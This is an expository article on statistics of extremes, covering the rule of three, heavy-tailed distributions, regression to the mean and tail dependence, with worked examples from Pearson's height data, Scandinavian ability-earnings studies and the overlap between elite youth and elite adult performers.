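# Why rare extremes are hard to predict from ordinary samples: tail statistics and the limits of extrapolation

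## What a sample can and cannot say about its extremes

In statistics, the tail of a distribution is the part far from its centre, where observations are few. Many practical questions concern the tail: how high to build a sea wall, how many people the next great war might kill, how often a language model that nearly always behaves well will give dangerous instructions. But the data come mostly from the middle. For each great flood, an engineer has thousands of ordinary tides on record. Predicting the extreme from the ordinary requires extrapolation, which means estimating what happens at or beyond the edge of the observed values. Extrapolation sometimes works well, and much of the statistics of extremes is about finding out when it does.

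A distribution describes how often each value of a quantity occurs. The best known is the bell curve, also called the Gaussian or normal distribution. It is defined by its mean, which is the centre, and its standard deviation (SD), the usual unit of distance from the centre. About 68% of a Gaussian population lies within one SD of the mean and about 95% within two. "+4 SD" means four SDs above the mean.

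### Fathers and sons

Human height is the standard teaching example, largely because of data that Karl Pearson and Alice Lee published in 1903. Their study of British families included 1,078 father-son pairs. The fathers averaged 67.69 inches and the sons 68.68, according to course slides from Brown University. The fathers' standard deviation was 2.74 inches (R-bloggers, 2016), and the sons' was about the same.

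The two sets of heights are loosely correlated. The correlation coefficient r measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line together, on a scale from −1 to 1, and here it is 0.50. The regression line predicts sons' heights from their fathers' heights, and it is the straight line with the smallest sum of squared errors in the sons' heights. Its slope equals r times the sons' SD divided by the fathers' SD, so the predicted height of a son rises by about half an inch for each additional inch of his father's height. Chance's *Mommy’s Baby, Daddy’s Maybe*, an article on Pearson and Lee's work, evaluates their equation at two points. Fathers who are 64 inches tall have sons who average about 67 inches, and fathers who are 72 inches tall have sons who average about 71. The eight-inch gap between the fathers shrinks to four inches between the sons' averages, an effect called regression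 to the mean.

Individual sons' heights scatter widely around the regression line. The SD of this scatter is the SD of all sons' heights multiplied by √(1 − r²), or about 2.4 inches. That is only 13% less than the SD for all sons, so knowing a father's height barely narrows the guess about his son's. The correlation also has sampling error. In Rafalab's *Regression*, a textbook chapter using a different set of 179 father-son pairs, repeated random samples of 25 pairs gave correlations averaging 0.43 with a standard error of 0.16. A researcher with only 25 pairs might easily report 0.25 or 0.6.

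The tallest of Pearson's fathers stood 75.4 inches, about 2.8 standard deviations above the mean. The regression line predicts a height of about 72.5 inches for his son, with a residual standard deviation of 2.4 inches. The same equation also gives a prediction for a father of 80 inches, although nobody in the sample came near that height.

### Counting the tail

Unsurprisingly, no father reached +3 SD. The Gaussian formula gives the share of a population above any threshold, and that share falls very fast as the threshold rises.

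| Threshold | Number above it in a Gaussian population of one million | Expected number in a sample of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| +1 SD | 158,700 | 1,587 |
| +2 SD | 22,750 | 228 |
| +3 SD | 1,350 | 13.5 |
| +4 SD | 32 | 0.3 |
| +5 SD | 0.3 | 0.003 |

The expected count falls by a larger factor with each further standard deviation. Going from +3 to +4 SD divides it by 43, and going from +4 to +5 divides it by 110. In a sample the size of Pearson's, the expected number of fathers above +3 SD is 1.5, and nearly one such sample in four has none by chance alone.

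A sample of 10,000 people is large by the standards of most research, but about three times in four it contains nobody above +4 SD, and only about one such sample in 350 includes anyone above +5 SD. Estimates of how many people lie above +5 SD therefore depend on the formula for the normal distribution, with a mean and an SD estimated from people in the middle. Small errors in those estimates matter more farther from the mean. If the true SD is 10% larger than the estimate, the share of people above the supposed +2 SD is about 50% larger than predicted, which a researcher with 10,000 cases would notice at once. The share above the supposed +5 SD is nearly ten times as large as predicted, but nobody would notice because the expected count in the sample rises only from 0.003 to 0.03.

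### When the count is zero

An event that never occurs in a sample can still have a rate above zero. If it has not occurred in n patients, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3/n, provided that n exceeds 30. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons of this after some had reported rates of zero during the boom in endoscopic operations.

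If an event never occurs in n independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its probability is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the event has probability p in each trial, the probability of seeing none in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Any higher rate would produce at least one event in more than 95% of samples of that size.

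According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance prescribes the rule for side effects that never appeared in a drug's trials, and the rule also applies to subgroups. If none of the 1,500 patients in a trial had liver failure, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 500. If only 100 of those patients were elderly, the rate among the elderly could be as high as 3 in 100.

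If none of the 10,000 people is above +5 SD, the count alone supports a ceiling of 3 in 10,000 on the share of the population above that level. Under a Gaussian distribution, the share is 0.3 in a million, about a thousand times lower. That difference comes entirely from assuming a bell curve.

People often wrongly use an upper limit as a best guess. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule can, paradoxically, assign unobserved side effects a higher frequency than they really have. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn that choosing the 95% bound out of caution may backfire when further calculations build on it. They recommend a Bayesian analysis instead, which starts from a probability distribution over the possible rates (the prior) and updates it with the data. They want the prior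 to contain real knowledge, because supposedly neutral priors can disagree with each other. After 10,000 trials without an event, for instance, a uniform prior gives an expected rate of about 1 in 10,000, while the Jeffreys prior, another common default, gives half that. With no events observed, the estimate depends heavily on the prior, so it seems better to choose the prior deliberately.

### Light tails and heavy tails

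The Gaussian is light-tailed, meaning its extremes become rare at least exponentially fast. A heavy-tailed distribution thins out more slowly than exponentially, so single cases can dominate a total. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) contrasts the heights of American men with the sizes of American towns. Even the most unusual man is within about a factor of two of the average height. The average city, town or village had 8,226 inhabitants in the 2000 census, but that figure is of little use for most purposes because a large part of the population lives in cities several orders of magnitude bigger.

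The simplest heavy tail is a power law, in which the chance of exceeding x is proportional to x⁻ᵃ. A smaller value of a, the tail exponent, means a heavier tail. Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, illustrates the case a = 2 with wealth. If 1 person in 62.5 owns more than $1 million, then 1 in 250 owns more than $2 million, 1 in 1,000 more than $4 million and 1 in 4,000 more than $8 million. Each doubling of the threshold divides the number of people above it by four. In a Gaussian population, each doubling divides the number by a larger factor than the last, about 7 from +1 to +2 standard deviations, 700 from +2 to +4 and 50 billion from +4 to +8.

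(Published exponents need some care. Clauset and colleagues, like Newman on his own in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, write the law for the probability density, whose exponent is one higher. A tail exponent of 2 is a 3 in their notation.)

Extremes also come about differently under thin and fat tails. Taleb compares two 3-SD events, which have a probability of 1.8 in a million under a Gaussian, with a single 6-SD event, which has a probability of about 1 in a billion. So if the heights of two strangers add up to 4.1 metres, the most likely combination is two people of 2.05 metres each. Wealth has a fat tail, so if two strangers together own $36 million, the most likely combination is one rich person and one with next to nothing. A researcher can therefore learn much less from a sample of people's wealth than from a sample of their heights, because average wealth depends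 heavily on a few people whom the sample may have missed, and the sample average settles slowly as the sample grows.

### Why a modest sample often fails to tell them apart

Even with differences this large, a decent sample often does not reveal which kind of tail it came from, because the differences lie where the sample has few observations or none.

The Student t distribution with four degrees of freedom is bell-shaped, but its tails follow a power law with exponent 4. When it is rescaled to the same SD as a Gaussian, about 23,700 people in a population of one million lie above +2 SD, compared with 22,750 under the Gaussian. Detecting that difference by counting would take roughly 100,000 cases. The relative difference is much larger further out, with about 2,400 people compared with 32 above +4 SD, and about 1,050 compared with 0.3 above +5 SD. A sample of 10,000 would be enough to tell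 the two distributions apart, since the heavy-tailed one would put about 24 people above +4 SD. A sample of 100 would contain nobody above +4 SD about four times in five, even if the tail were heavy. The t distribution's sharper peak also helps distinguish it from the Gaussian, but not reliably with only 100 cases.

Clauset and colleagues ran a similar comparison on other shapes. They drew artificial samples from a power law, an exponential distribution and a log-normal one (in which the logarithm of the quantity is Gaussian), and checked whether a test could reject the power law when it was false. The test finds the best-fitting power law and measures the largest gap between its cumulative distribution and that of the data. It then generates many artificial samples from the fitted law, refits each one, and counts how many show a larger gap than the data did. If 10% or fewer do, the researcher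 rejects the power law. With 100 observations or fewer, the average share was above 10% for all three distributions. The test began to reject the power law for the log-normal and exponential samples only as they grew larger.

Their exponential case shows how much the choice of curve can change a forecast. The distribution started at 15 and had a rate of 0.125. The power law that best fits such data has a tail exponent of about 2.6. It gives a 1 in 430 chance of a value of 150 or more, ten times the starting point, while the true exponential gives 1 in 21 million. Clauset and colleagues, discussing major earthquakes and meteor impacts, make the general point that two curves may be indistinguishable over the range of the data and still lead to enormously different forecasts of rare events.

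A large sample helps less than it might seem. Newman generated a million random numbers from a known power law, and the far end of their histogram was still ragged because so few of them fell there. Estimates can also err towards too much caution. *The Effect of Limited Sample Sizes* (2016), a study of estimation methods for solar data, notes that power-law behaviour often stops beyond some point, so a researcher who extends the law past that point will predict too many extreme events.

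Taleb stresses that an observation 20 standard deviations from the mean rules out a light tail, whereas a long record without large deviations does not rule out a heavy one. He cites the Argentine stock market, where a single day, 12 August 2019, showed that the tail was thicker than the earlier record suggested. He does allow people to trust a light tail when they understand the process very well, which covers many cases. For example, we can dismiss the possibility of a man five metres tall more because of what we know about bones and growth than because of the size of any sample. Clauset and colleagues also tell researchers to combine statistical tests with prior knowledge of which models are reasonable.

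### How far a regression line can carry

Predicting one quantity from another has its own error formula. For a simple regression fitted to n cases, the variance of the error in predicting a new case at the value x₀ is

σ² × [1 + 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²]

Here σ² is the residual variance, x̄ is the mean of the predictor in the data, and the sum runs over all n cases. The 1 is the residual variation of the new case itself, which remains however much data is collected. The 1/n comes from uncertainty about the height of the line. The last term comes from uncertainty about its slope. An error in the slope shifts the prediction in proportion to the distance from x̄, so this term grows with the square of that distance.

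The formula's prediction error rises surprisingly little for extreme fathers. For a father at +4 SD, or 78.7 inches, a regression on 25 pairs has a prediction error about 31% larger than the residual SD. With Pearson's 1,078 pairs, the increase is less than 1%. By this formula, Pearson's data predict the height of this man's son (about 74 inches, and probably within five inches of that) almost exactly as precisely as the height of an average man's son, even though the tallest father in the data was more than three inches shorter than this man.

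The formula is reliable beyond the data only if the relation stays straight and the scatter around it stays the same, and Pearson's sample provides no evidence on either point above 75.4 inches. If most men of 78 inches or more owed their height to a growth disorder that they did not pass on, their sons would be of roughly ordinary height, about five inches shorter than predicted, and the calculation would give no sign of this. The formula therefore understates the uncertainty of an extrapolation. Adding more fathers of ordinary height to the sample makes the understatement worse, because the stated error shrinks while the chance that the line bends beyond the data stays the same.

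### Three questions about extremes

People who ask whether extremes are predictable may be asking any of three questions, and good evidence on one can be useless for another. With Pearson's families, for example, one could ask how many British men of 1900 were taller than 80 inches, how tall the sons of such men were, or whether the same regression line would have held for sons raised on a far better diet than anyone in the sample had.

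How often an extreme occurs depends on the shape of a single distribution's tail. This applies to floods, wars, and rare harmful outputs from language models. More observations of the same process help, but those useful for estimating the tail accumulate slowly.

How a case that is extreme on one measure will fare on another depends on how the two measures are related. An admissions office may know precisely how many applicants score above +4 SD on a test and still have little idea how their careers will turn out, because predicting that requires knowing how strongly scores correlate with career outcomes and how much outcomes vary among people with the same score. The same applies to anyone who picks the best of many candidates by an imperfect score.

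Predicting cases outside any population yet observed is a different kind of problem, because conditions may have changed. Examples include an AI system more capable than any yet built and the son on the better diet. Measuring another thousand of Pearson's families would hardly help predict the son's height. Knowing how nutrition affects growth would help more, as would data on fathers and sons from another country where diets had already improved.

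## High test scores and exceptional success

Ability tests taken in youth predict a good deal about later life, and most extremely successful people scored well on them. But the highest scorers are seldom the highest achievers. Gregory Lewis (2014) argued in *Why the tails come apart* that this needs no special explanation, because it happens with almost any two quantities whose correlation is below 1.

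His examples come mostly from sport. Players in the NBA, the American basketball league, average about 6 feet 7 inches, but many thousands of American men are taller than that and do not play in it. The tennis players with the fastest serves on record were not the best players of their time. As for money, Lewis guesses that Bill Gates is at about +4 SD in intelligence, which would only place him among the cleverest tens of thousands. (He also puts 6 feet 7 within a couple of SDs of the median American man. It is more than three SDs above, so height predicts a place in the NBA better than he suggests.)

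One possible explanation is that too much of a good trait does harm. Very tall basketball players, for example, may lack agility. Lewis expects such hidden trade-offs to be common, but he finds it odd that every pair of predictor and outcome should have one. His more general explanation is that success also depends on factors the predictor doesn't measure.

### What a score of +4 SD predicts

Suppose a test score and a later outcome are both Gaussian, with a correlation of r. As with fathers and sons, the expected outcome in SDs is r times the score. If r is 0.5, someone who scored +4 SD has an expected outcome of +2 SD, and actual outcomes scatter around that with an SD of 0.87. To reach +4 SD on the outcome, this person has to beat the expectation by 2 SDs, which is 2.3 times the SD of the scatter. The chance of that is about 1%, more than 300 times the rate in the general population.

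| Correlation | Expected outcome after a score of +4 SD | Chance of an outcome above +4 SD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | +1.2 SD | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | +2.0 SD | 1% |
| 0.7 | +2.8 SD | 5% |
| 0.9 | +3.6 SD | 18% |
| 0.99 | +3.96 SD | 39% |

The chance stays below one half however strong the correlation, because the expected outcome is always a little under +4 SD.

Regression to the mean also applies when going from outcomes back to scores. If the two correlate at 0.5, people whose outcome is +4 SD have an average score of +2 SD. In a population of one million, about 32 people exceed +4 SD on the score and about 32 exceed it on the outcome, but on average only 0.5 people exceed it on both. The same effect appears on a smaller scale in Pearson's families, where a Gaussian model gives the tallest father's son only about a 2% chance of being the tallest of the sons.

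The score remains the best guide available. Lewis points out that a man of 6 feet 11 is still a better bet at basketball than a man of 6 feet 4. Similarly, a donor who ranks hundreds of charities has probably not put the best one first, but the top-ranked charity is still the best choice because the donor does not know which of the others is better.

### Why the winner often comes from one step down

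Lewis explains the gap with a toy model in which wealth depends only on intelligence and conscientiousness. The two traits are Gaussian, independent and equally important. Ten people have an intelligence of +4 SD. Because the traits are independent, these people have average conscientiousness on average, and with only ten of them, Lewis would not expect anyone to reach +2 SD. Many more people have an intelligence of +3 SD, so the most conscientious of them is likely to be more conscientious than anyone in the group of ten.

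Lewis estimates that about 500 people are at +3 SD, but the Gaussian curve is 33 times as high there as at +4 SD, so the number should be about 330. His argument still holds with the corrected number. The most conscientious of the ten people at +4 SD is at +1.5 SD in conscientiousness on average, for a total of about 5.5. The most conscientious of the 330 people at +3 SD is at +2.9 SD on average, for a total of about 5.9. The richest person in the two groups comes from the larger one about seven times in ten. The best total among the roughly 4,000 people at +2 SD is lower, at about 5.6. The richest person of all is therefore likely to be near +3 SD on both traits.

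This reversal affects only the best person in each group. On average the people at +4 SD are still richer than the people at +3 SD, and by the full difference in intelligence. (Anyone who studies only the richest people in this model will find intelligence and conscientiousness negatively correlated among them, a trap for research on elite performers.)

Lewis also gives a geometric version of the argument, but it contains an error. The deviations of N people's scores from the average form a vector in N-dimensional space, and the deviations of their outcomes form a second vector. The cosine of the angle between them is r, but Lewis takes it to be R-squared, the share of the variance in the outcome that the predictor accounts for, which here equals r². He concludes that someone who scores +4 SD on a predictor with an R-squared of 0.5 has an expected outcome of +2 SD.

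That is correct for an r of 0.5, but such a predictor accounts for only a quarter of the variance. An R-squared of 0.5 means an r of 0.71 and an expected outcome of +2.8 SD. His toy model gives the same answer. In that model, intelligence accounts for half the variance in wealth and the SD of the total is 1.41, so a person with an intelligence of 4 and average conscientiousness is at 4/1.41, or +2.8 SD, in wealth. The mistake makes good predictors look weaker at the extremes than they are.

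### Any narrow slice weakens a correlation

A test correlates only weakly with success among people who all scored in the top 1%, but scores can still matter there, because a correlation shrinks in any narrow band of scores. Statisticians call this range restriction. If the correlation is 0.50 in a whole Gaussian population, it is 0.33 among the top half of scorers, 0.23 among the top tenth and 0.18 among the top hundredth. It is only 0.04 among the middle tenth, whose scores all lie within about an eighth of an SD of the average.

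The objection that there is nothing special about the tail is right as far as the correlation goes. In each band, an additional SD of score still goes with half an SD of outcome, and the scatter around the line is still 0.87 SD. The only difference that bears on the correlation is how widely scores vary within each band. But the tail also contains fewer people. Far more people score just below the very top than at it, which gives the larger group more chances to produce the single best outcome.

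Researchers who want to know whether a test still works among high scorers therefore do better to compare slopes than correlations. Correlations are even harder to interpret when the relation is curved. *The Search for Personality–Intelligence Relations* discusses personality traits for which the middle is best and both extremes are bad. For such a trait, a sample from part of the range could give a correlation that is positive, negative or close to zero.

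### Residual variation, test ceilings and real bends

If success appears to level off at the highest test scores, possible reasons include residual variation, a test with too few hard questions, and a real change in the relation between scores and success. These produce different patterns in the data.

With Gaussian residual variation, expected achievement rises linearly with ability, so each additional SD of ability brings the same expected gain. The slope is below 1, which is enough to make the highest scorers and the highest achievers different people.

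A test ceiling gives the same top mark to people of different ability, and its effect on a graph of scores and income depends on how people are grouped. If they are grouped by income, the average score levels off among the rich because the cleverest of them cannot score above the maximum. Grouping by score instead makes the average income of the top group look unusually high, since that group includes everyone beyond the ceiling. A harder test removes both effects.

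The threshold hypothesis is the best-known claim that the relation between ability and success changes at high levels of ability. *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise* describes it as the idea that aptitude and creativity rise together only up to a certain level, after which the relation disappears or turns negative. Some researchers place the plateau at an IQ of around 120, or about the 91st percentile, according to *Understanding the functional form of the relationship between childhood cognitive ability*. That paper also gives a reason one might expect a plateau in people's finances. Understanding complicated financial information may take a certain minimum of ability, and above that minimum other traits may matter more.

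### Following high scorers

Testing for a bend requires people of very high ability and a test that can tell them apart. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY), an American project, got both by giving the SAT, a university admissions exam, to seventh-graders aged about 12 or 13. Children who would all come near full marks on a test for their own age got widely different scores on the SAT. The project has followed more than 5,000 people in five cohorts, most of them found through this early testing. *Developmental Histories* reports links between these early scores and patents, publications and university tenure. *What We Know, Are Still Getting Wrong, and Have Yet to Learn* adds that SAT scores at age 13 predicted achievements more than two decades later.

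Estimates of how far gifted children outperform the general population vary widely. *Improving Gifted Talent Development Can Help Solve Multiple Consequential Real-World Problems* reports rates of doctorates, publications, patents and tenure two to eight times those of the general population. *Sustained Attention in Intellectually Gifted Children Assessed Using a Continuous Performance Test* gives a multiple of 50 for PhDs. If 1% of the population earned PhDs, a multiple of 50 would require half the gifted group to earn one, so the two figures probably describe differently selected groups.

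Comparing children in the top 1% with the general population cannot rule out a plateau, because they would outdo the average person even if score differences among them had no effect. Testing for a plateau requires comparing higher and lower scorers within the top 1%. *Improving Gifted Talent Development* reports no threshold there for a wide range of outcomes, and *Examining the Existence of Cognitive Thresholds in Highly Quantitative College Courses* cites research in which academic performance keeps rising with ability among the top 1%. The latter also cautions that a relation can keep rising without being linear, so these results are compatible with smaller gains per SD at higher scores.

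Brown, Wai and Chabris (2021) tested the opposite worry, that high ability eventually does harm, in *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?* They used four representative cohort studies with 48,558 people in the United States and Britain, the earliest starting in 1957. They compared ability in youth with later occupational, educational, health and social outcomes, first with a straight line and then allowing a curve. The straight line accounted for between 0.2% and 25.6% of the variance on average, depending on the outcome, and allowing a curve added about 0.1%. Most curves that looked larger did not reappear in other cohorts or later survey waves. Brown and colleagues found no outcome for which more ability was a drawback, and no threshold beyond which it stopped helping.

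(The strongest of those average links, 25.6% of the variance, corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5. For many outcomes, then, a person at +4 SD has a lower expected result than the +2 SD in the worked example.)

This is strong evidence against a plateau at an IQ of 100 or 120, because some 4,400 people in a sample of 48,558 should be above 120. It is much weaker evidence about the far tail. A Gaussian sample of that size would have about 66 people above +3 SD and one or two above +4 SD, so even a sharp bend at +3 SD would hardly change the share of variance a curve explains across the whole sample.

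### Are the top earners the cleverest?

Sweden, Finland and Norway tested the cognitive ability of most young men at conscription, and tax registers show what those men earned later. In *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023) grouped Swedish men by wage, rather than by test score, and compared the average ability of each group. Average ability rose strongly with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at about one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men who earned just less than they did. Average ability also levelled off at high occupational prestige, though less clearly.

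*Are the best-paying jobs with the highest prestige done by individuals* (2023), a post on the blog Wash Park Prophet, quotes the paper's description of its methods. The sample consisted of 59,387 Swedish-born men who took the test at 18 or 19, in years when at least 90% of each cohort enlisted. Each had 11 years of labour-market records centred on age 40. The test gave a score from 1 to 9, with a mean of 5.45 and an SD of 1.98.

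The level of the plateau is unsurprising. If ability and earnings rank form a Gaussian pair with a correlation of 0.4, the top 1% of earners, who average about 2.7 SDs above the mean in earnings rank, have an expected ability of +1.1 SD. The same reasoning applies to a finding by Renée Adams, reported in the NZ Herald, that the median head of a large Swedish company, with an income in the top 0.1%, is in the top 17% for cognitive ability. That is also about +1 SD, and a correlation of 0.3 is enough to produce it.

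The flatness is harder to explain. In the same Gaussian model, men at the 90th percentile of earnings have an expected ability only 0.5 SD above average, so the curve should climb by more than half an SD from there to the top 1%. The ceiling of the nine-point scale explains little of the missing climb. A mark of 9 is 1.8 SDs above the Swedish average, and with these numbers the ceiling would lower the top 1%'s average by only about 0.1 SD. It also could not make the top 1% score lower than men who earn less.

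Keuschnigg and colleagues attribute the plateau to family resources and luck. They argue that well-connected families get their sons into the best-paid jobs and an early lucky break can grow into a large difference in pay. Fortune (2023) quotes their conclusion that men with extraordinary wages are no "more deserving than those who earn only half those wages." The data do not measure luck, so this explanation is an inference from the shape of the curve.

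Oikofuge's blog post *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* explains a theoretical model that Denrell and Liu published in 2012. Simulated agents of differing skill go through repeated trials, and each success makes the next more likely. Highly skilled agents succeed often, but they are rare, and good luck can hardly improve their record. Moderately skilled agents are common, and a few of them reach the top through early luck. If the feedback is strong enough, the agents with the most successes are less skilled on average than those with somewhat fewer. Large random noise can have a similar effect. More skill still improves every agent's chances in the model, so a plateau in ability among top earners does not show that additional ability stops helping.

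The plateau found in Sweden did not appear in Finland. Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, repeated the Swedish analysis with Finnish conscripts, using 336,000 men in his strictest sample and earnings at the same ages, 35 to 45. The Finnish curve closely resembled the Swedish one below the top tenth of earners, but became steeper within it. The average test score of the top 1% was at the 80th percentile, 12 percentiles above that of men at the 90th percentile of earnings. The share of men in the highest of the nine ability bands reached 29% in the top 1%, whereas in Sweden that share fell steeply above the 97th percentile of earnings.

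Terviö checked several possible sources of error in the data. He replaced the nine-point mark with a nearly continuous score, and the shape hardly changed. His wage data were top-coded, meaning Statistics Finland had replaced each wage in the top 1% with the median of that group. This blurs differences among the highest earners, so it would tend to hide a steep rise rather than create one.

The full study, Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö's *Steeper at the Top* (2024), added Norway and covered over 350,000 men in each country. The results were very similar in both countries, according to the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024). Men in the top 1% of earners scored 1 SD higher than median earners, who scored about 0.5 SD higher than the bottom 1%. Some high scorers earned very little, but hardly any of the lowest scorers were among the top earners.

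Part of the steepening comes from the choice of axis. Percentiles lie further apart in SDs near the top than in the middle, so a plot of ability against earnings percentile curves upwards even if the underlying Gaussian relation is straight. But the scatter in ability also narrowed, whereas a Gaussian pair would have the same scatter throughout. In Terviö's data, the middle half of men spanned about 1.5 SDs of ability in the lower half of the earnings distribution and only 0.9 SDs at the top. A test ceiling might account for some of the narrowing, since each of the three Finnish subtests had only 40 questions. Taken at face value, though, the data show ability and earnings more closely tied at the top than a Gaussian model allows.

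It is unclear why Sweden's results differ. Terviö suggests that the countries may distinguish wages from capital income differently, which would mostly affect the rich. He also notes that Swedes took the test before service, while Finns took it during their first weeks in the army. If future top earners in Sweden tended not to take it seriously, their scores would be too low. He could not think of a mechanism that would cause a real economic difference between the two countries. Two countries show no plateau, and their samples are larger, so the plateau looks more like something peculiar to Sweden or its data than a general feature of high earnings. None of these studies reaches much beyond the top 1% of earners, so they cannot show what happens at +4 SD.

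### When extremes coincide

Lewis argues that when two correlated quantities are plotted against each other, the points form a rough ellipse, which has no sharp corner where the highest values of both could meet. He acknowledges in a footnote that something has to make the points form an ellipse, and guesses that a weaker condition on their outline would be enough. Even a perfect ellipse does not guarantee that the highest values of the two quantities occur at different points.

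Tail dependence measures whether they do. It is the chance that one quantity is extreme given that the other is, in the limit of ever greater extremes. More exactly, take the people in the top fraction q on the first measure, find the share of them who are also in the top fraction q on the second, and let q shrink towards zero. For a Gaussian pair this share goes to zero for any r below 1. For a pair that follows a Student t distribution, it does not. If the t distribution has ν degrees of freedom, the limit is

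2 × P(T > √((ν + 1)(1 − r)/(1 + r)))

where T is a Student t variable with ν + 1 degrees of freedom. With r at 0.5 and 4 degrees of freedom, the square root is 1.29 and the limit is about 0.25.

| Group on the first measure | Share also in that group on the second, Gaussian pair | Same share, Student t pair |
|---|---|---|
| Top 5% | 24% | 34% |
| Top 1% | 13% | 29% |
| Top 0.1% | 5% | 26% |
| Limit | 0% | 25% |

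Both pairs in the table have an r of 0.5, and the contours of their clouds are ellipses of the same shape, but the clouds thin out at different rates from one ellipse to the next. As the sample grows, the chance that one person comes first on both measures falls towards zero in the Gaussian case, as Lewis says, but levels off above zero in the Student t case.

A Student t pair shows how this can happen. It consists of two correlated Gaussian quantities multiplied by the same random factor, which is usually close to 1 but occasionally large. A large factor pushes both quantities far from their averages at once. Even if the Gaussian quantities are uncorrelated, the shared factor produces a tail dependence of about 0.08. Extremes therefore tend to coincide when they share a cause, but not when each depends on separate luck, as in Lewis's model of wealth.

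A modest sample will usually not show whether the Gaussian or the Student t case holds. Among 1,000 people, 50 are in the top 5% on the first measure, and the expected number who are also in the top 5% on the second is about 12 in the Gaussian case and about 17 in the Student t case. For the ten people in the top 1%, the expected overlap is 1.3 or 2.9. Chance can easily hide differences of that size. Knowing only that r is 0.5 is therefore not enough to tell whether the two sets of extremes will overlap by a quarter or hardly at all.

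Mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis are the best-known case of underestimating how likely extremes are to occur together. Banks and rating agencies often valued pools of mortgages with a Gaussian copula. A copula is the part of a joint distribution that describes how quantities depend on each other, separate from how each is distributed on its own. The safest slices of a pool lost money only if many borrowers defaulted at once, which a Gaussian copula with a moderate correlation makes very unlikely. But house prices fell across the United States, borrowers in different states defaulted together, and many slices with the highest credit rating lost money. The copula was one of several faults. Many loans were also worse than their paperwork suggested, and some models took their correlations from years of rising house prices. A Student t copula with the same correlation would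 have made mass defaults look more likely, but data from those calm years would have been a poor guide to how heavy its tail should be.

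## Childhood performance of world-class adults

When two normally distributed measures have a correlation of 0.5, only 13% of the people in the top 1% on one are also in the top 1% on the other. *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (Güllich, Barth and colleagues, 2025) reports this kind of overlap between the best performers in youth and in adulthood. The review, published in *Science*, covers 19 datasets with 34,839 adult top performers, including Olympic champions, Nobel laureates and leading chess players. In sport, chess and education, the best young performers and the best adults were nearly 90% different people.

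The review also reports that adults who reached the highest level had, on average, done worse when young than adults who peaked just below it. Residual variation easily explains a low overlap, but not this negative link. Critics soon argued that the link came from how people had entered the samples.

### What "nearly 90% different" means

The sports figures come from a meta-analysis of more than 50,000 athletes across all the Olympic sports. Of the juniors who competed internationally in their teens, 82% never did so as seniors. Of the senior internationals, 72% had not competed at that level as juniors. Güllich and colleagues combine the two results into a single overlap:

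overlap = P / [1 + P × (1 − R)/R]

Here P is the share of elite juniors who become elite seniors (0.18), and R is the share of elite seniors who had been elite juniors (0.28). If there are J elite juniors, S elite seniors, and B people in both groups, then P = B/J and R = B/S. The formula reduces to B/(J + S − B), the number of people in both groups divided by the number in at least one. For the athletes this gives 12%, so the other 88% were in only one group.

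This measure makes groups look more different than most readers would expect. Two groups of equal size are 67% different if they share half their members, and 90% different if they share 18%. Sport for Life's *90% of Elite Youth Performers Never Become Elite Adults* uses the 90% difference in its title as if it were the share of international juniors who never reach that level as seniors, which is 82%.

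The top groups at each age can also be 90% different when early performance predicts adult performance well. If early and adult performance are jointly Gaussian with a correlation of 0.6, 19% of the top 1% at one age are also in the top 1% at the other, so about 90% of the people in either group are in only one of them. A correlation of 0.6 is higher than the one between the heights of Pearson's fathers and sons.

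When the groups differ in size, some difference in their membership is unavoidable. If one is the top 1% and the other the top 5%, the groups would be 80% different even with perfect prediction, because the whole 1% would fall inside the 5% and the remaining four-fifths of the larger group would have no match.

| Groups compared | Reported difference | With perfect prediction | With no relation |
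|---|---|---|---|
| International junior and senior athletes | nearly 90% | 36% | nearly 100% |
| Under-14 and senior top ten in chess | nearly 90% | about 85% | nearly 100% |
| Top 6.7% at secondary school and graduates of elite universities (about 5%) | about 90% | 25% | 97% |
| Top 1% in childhood ability and top 5% of earners | 99% | 80% | 99.2% |
| Graduates of elite schools (about 1%) and top 5% of earners | 92% | 80% | 99.2% |
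| Graduates of elite universities (about 5%) and top 5% of earners | 85% | 0% | 97% |

The last two columns follow from the group sizes. For the athletes, P and R together imply about 156 elite juniors for every 100 elite seniors, so even perfect prediction would leave a difference of 36%. The reported difference is far larger, so early results in sport clearly leave much of adult success unpredicted.

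The chess figure is much less informative. Between 2001 and 2006, 77 children appeared in the world's under-14 top ten, because every child soon grows too old for the list. Adults can stay in the senior top ten for many years, and only 26 players appeared there between April 2015 and March 2024. Excluding the ten players on each opening list, roughly 12 players a year joined the under-14 list and fewer than 2 a year joined the senior one. In the long run, then, only about 15% of the children could reach the senior top ten, even if nobody else joined it. A single generation may do better or worse, but a difference of nearly 90% is close to the minimum possible at these rates.

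The 99% for childhood ability and later earnings has the opposite problem, since it is close to what we would see if ability were unrelated to income. Two jointly Gaussian variables with a correlation of 0.4 would give 95%. The formula is valid only if P and R describe the same overlap, but here P comes from 2,329 gifted children followed forward and R from 3.9 million people in a different dataset. If the size of the overlap differs between the two sources, the combined figure has no clear meaning.

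The difference can also be large even when the link is strong. If the elite-school graduates are 1% of the population, a difference of 92% means that about 44% of them reached the top 5% of earners, nearly nine times the share in the general population.

### Why most champions were not junior champions

Güllich and colleagues acknowledge that early stars have far better prospects than other children. In seven samples totaling 1.8 million athletes, those who had reached a junior international championship had 49 times the odds of reaching a senior one. But more than 99% of young athletes never reach a junior championship, and most of the athletes who reach a senior one come from this group.

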